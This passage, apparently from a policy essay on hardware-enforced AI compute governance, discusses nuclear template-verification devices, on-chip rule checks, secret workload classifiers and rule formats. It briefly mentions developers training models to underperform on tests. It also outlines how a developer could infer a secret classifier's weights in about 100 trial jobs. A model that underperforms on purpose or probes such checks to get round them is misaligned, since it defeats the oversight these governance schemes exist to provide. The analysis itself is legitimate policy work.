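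The device counts 262,144 gamma rays, sorts them by energy into 12 groups and compares the counts with those from a reference object, called a template. Its software takes up about 4,000 bytes. The device clearly distinguished a cobalt source from the same source with a little caesium added, in 150 measurements of each that took two to three minutes apiece. The tests used laboratory sources rather than warheads, and the two countries would still have to negotiate how large a difference counts as a failure.

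A governed chip could borrow only part of this approach. A 6502 could compare an operation total with a limit, but at one megahertz it could handle at most about a megabyte of data a second, roughly a millionth of the traffic between an H100 and its neighbours. The closest equivalent is Petrie's licence-counting block, which has about nine times as many transistors as the 6502, still few enough for a rival's engineers to study each one.

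### Rules that must stay secret

Some rules, such as a classifier that recognises a banned workload, work better if owners can't read them. If the signers publish the classifier, a developer can test variations of the workload on his own computer until one passes. Offering him private dry runs would have the same effect, a drawback that plain thresholds don't have.

Keeping the classifier secret may not help for long. Suppose it computes a weighted sum of ten measurements and refuses jobs that score above a cut-off. A developer who can vary the measurements independently can work out the weights from ten points on the boundary between allowed and refused jobs. Halving an interval ten times locates each point to within about one part in a thousand, so about 100 trial jobs would be enough. A neural network would take more trials. The signers might notice the refusals, but only if the chips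 report them.

Secrecy also does less to protect the signers' own companies than to restrict everyone else's, because the governments that approve the classifier will know how it works. Chip owners in other countries would have to accept refusals they could neither predict nor challenge. These refusals would be common if the classifier stopped five lawful jobs for every banned one, as the 95% accurate classifier did in the earlier example.

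Dalrymple's condition that chips stop only under disclosed policies seems to rule out a secret classifier, although he would let a policy include confidential evaluation data. For example, a public rule could require every model above 10^25 operations to take a test with secret questions, so that developers can't train their models to underperform on it. Owners would know when the rule applies and what happens after a failure, but not whether the signers had chosen questions that mostly catch one country's models.

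The signers could publish a hash of the questions when the rule takes effect and the questions themselves when they replace the test. Owners could then confirm that nobody had changed the test while it was in use, and check the questions for bias. The same approach would work for a classifier, but owners would discover any unfairness only after it had stopped people's work. A safer compromise is to let secret classifiers flag jobs for inspectors while only public rules can stop a chip. A false alarm would then take up an inspector's time instead of halting a lawful job, but a banned job might finish before anyone looked at it.

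### Who actually reads the rules

One objection is that ministers will never read a rule in any format. They will rely on engineers, as they rely on physicists in nuclear negotiations, and good engineers can read bytecode.

Governments depend on experts with either format, but the experts' task differs greatly. With a small language, they have to study the evaluator thoroughly once. After that, several teams can check each new rule independently within days and compare their results. With general code, much of the examination starts again at each release, which could be every three months. Experts checking a rule in a small language can report an exact finding, such as "Unlisted developers will lose runs between 5 × 10^25 and 10^26 operations," which a diplomat can understand and a rival's experts can reproduce. Experts reviewing general code report a judgement, such as "We reviewed the program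 and found nothing suspicious," which the diplomat can only accept or reject.

The nuclear precedent also counts against the objection, since both sides had capable experts and still could not agree on a device. The precedent isn't conclusive, because no arms control treaty has yet required these measurements, and negotiators under pressure might have accepted an imperfect device.

AI models can now do much of the work of reading new rules, which helps governments with few engineers. But a small country may have to choose between an American and a Chinese model, and either may come from a country that signs the rules. A model's summary of a long program is also hard to check without reading the program. If a rule is written in a small format, the country could run an open-source comparison tool on its own computers and get the same list of affected workloads as everyone else.
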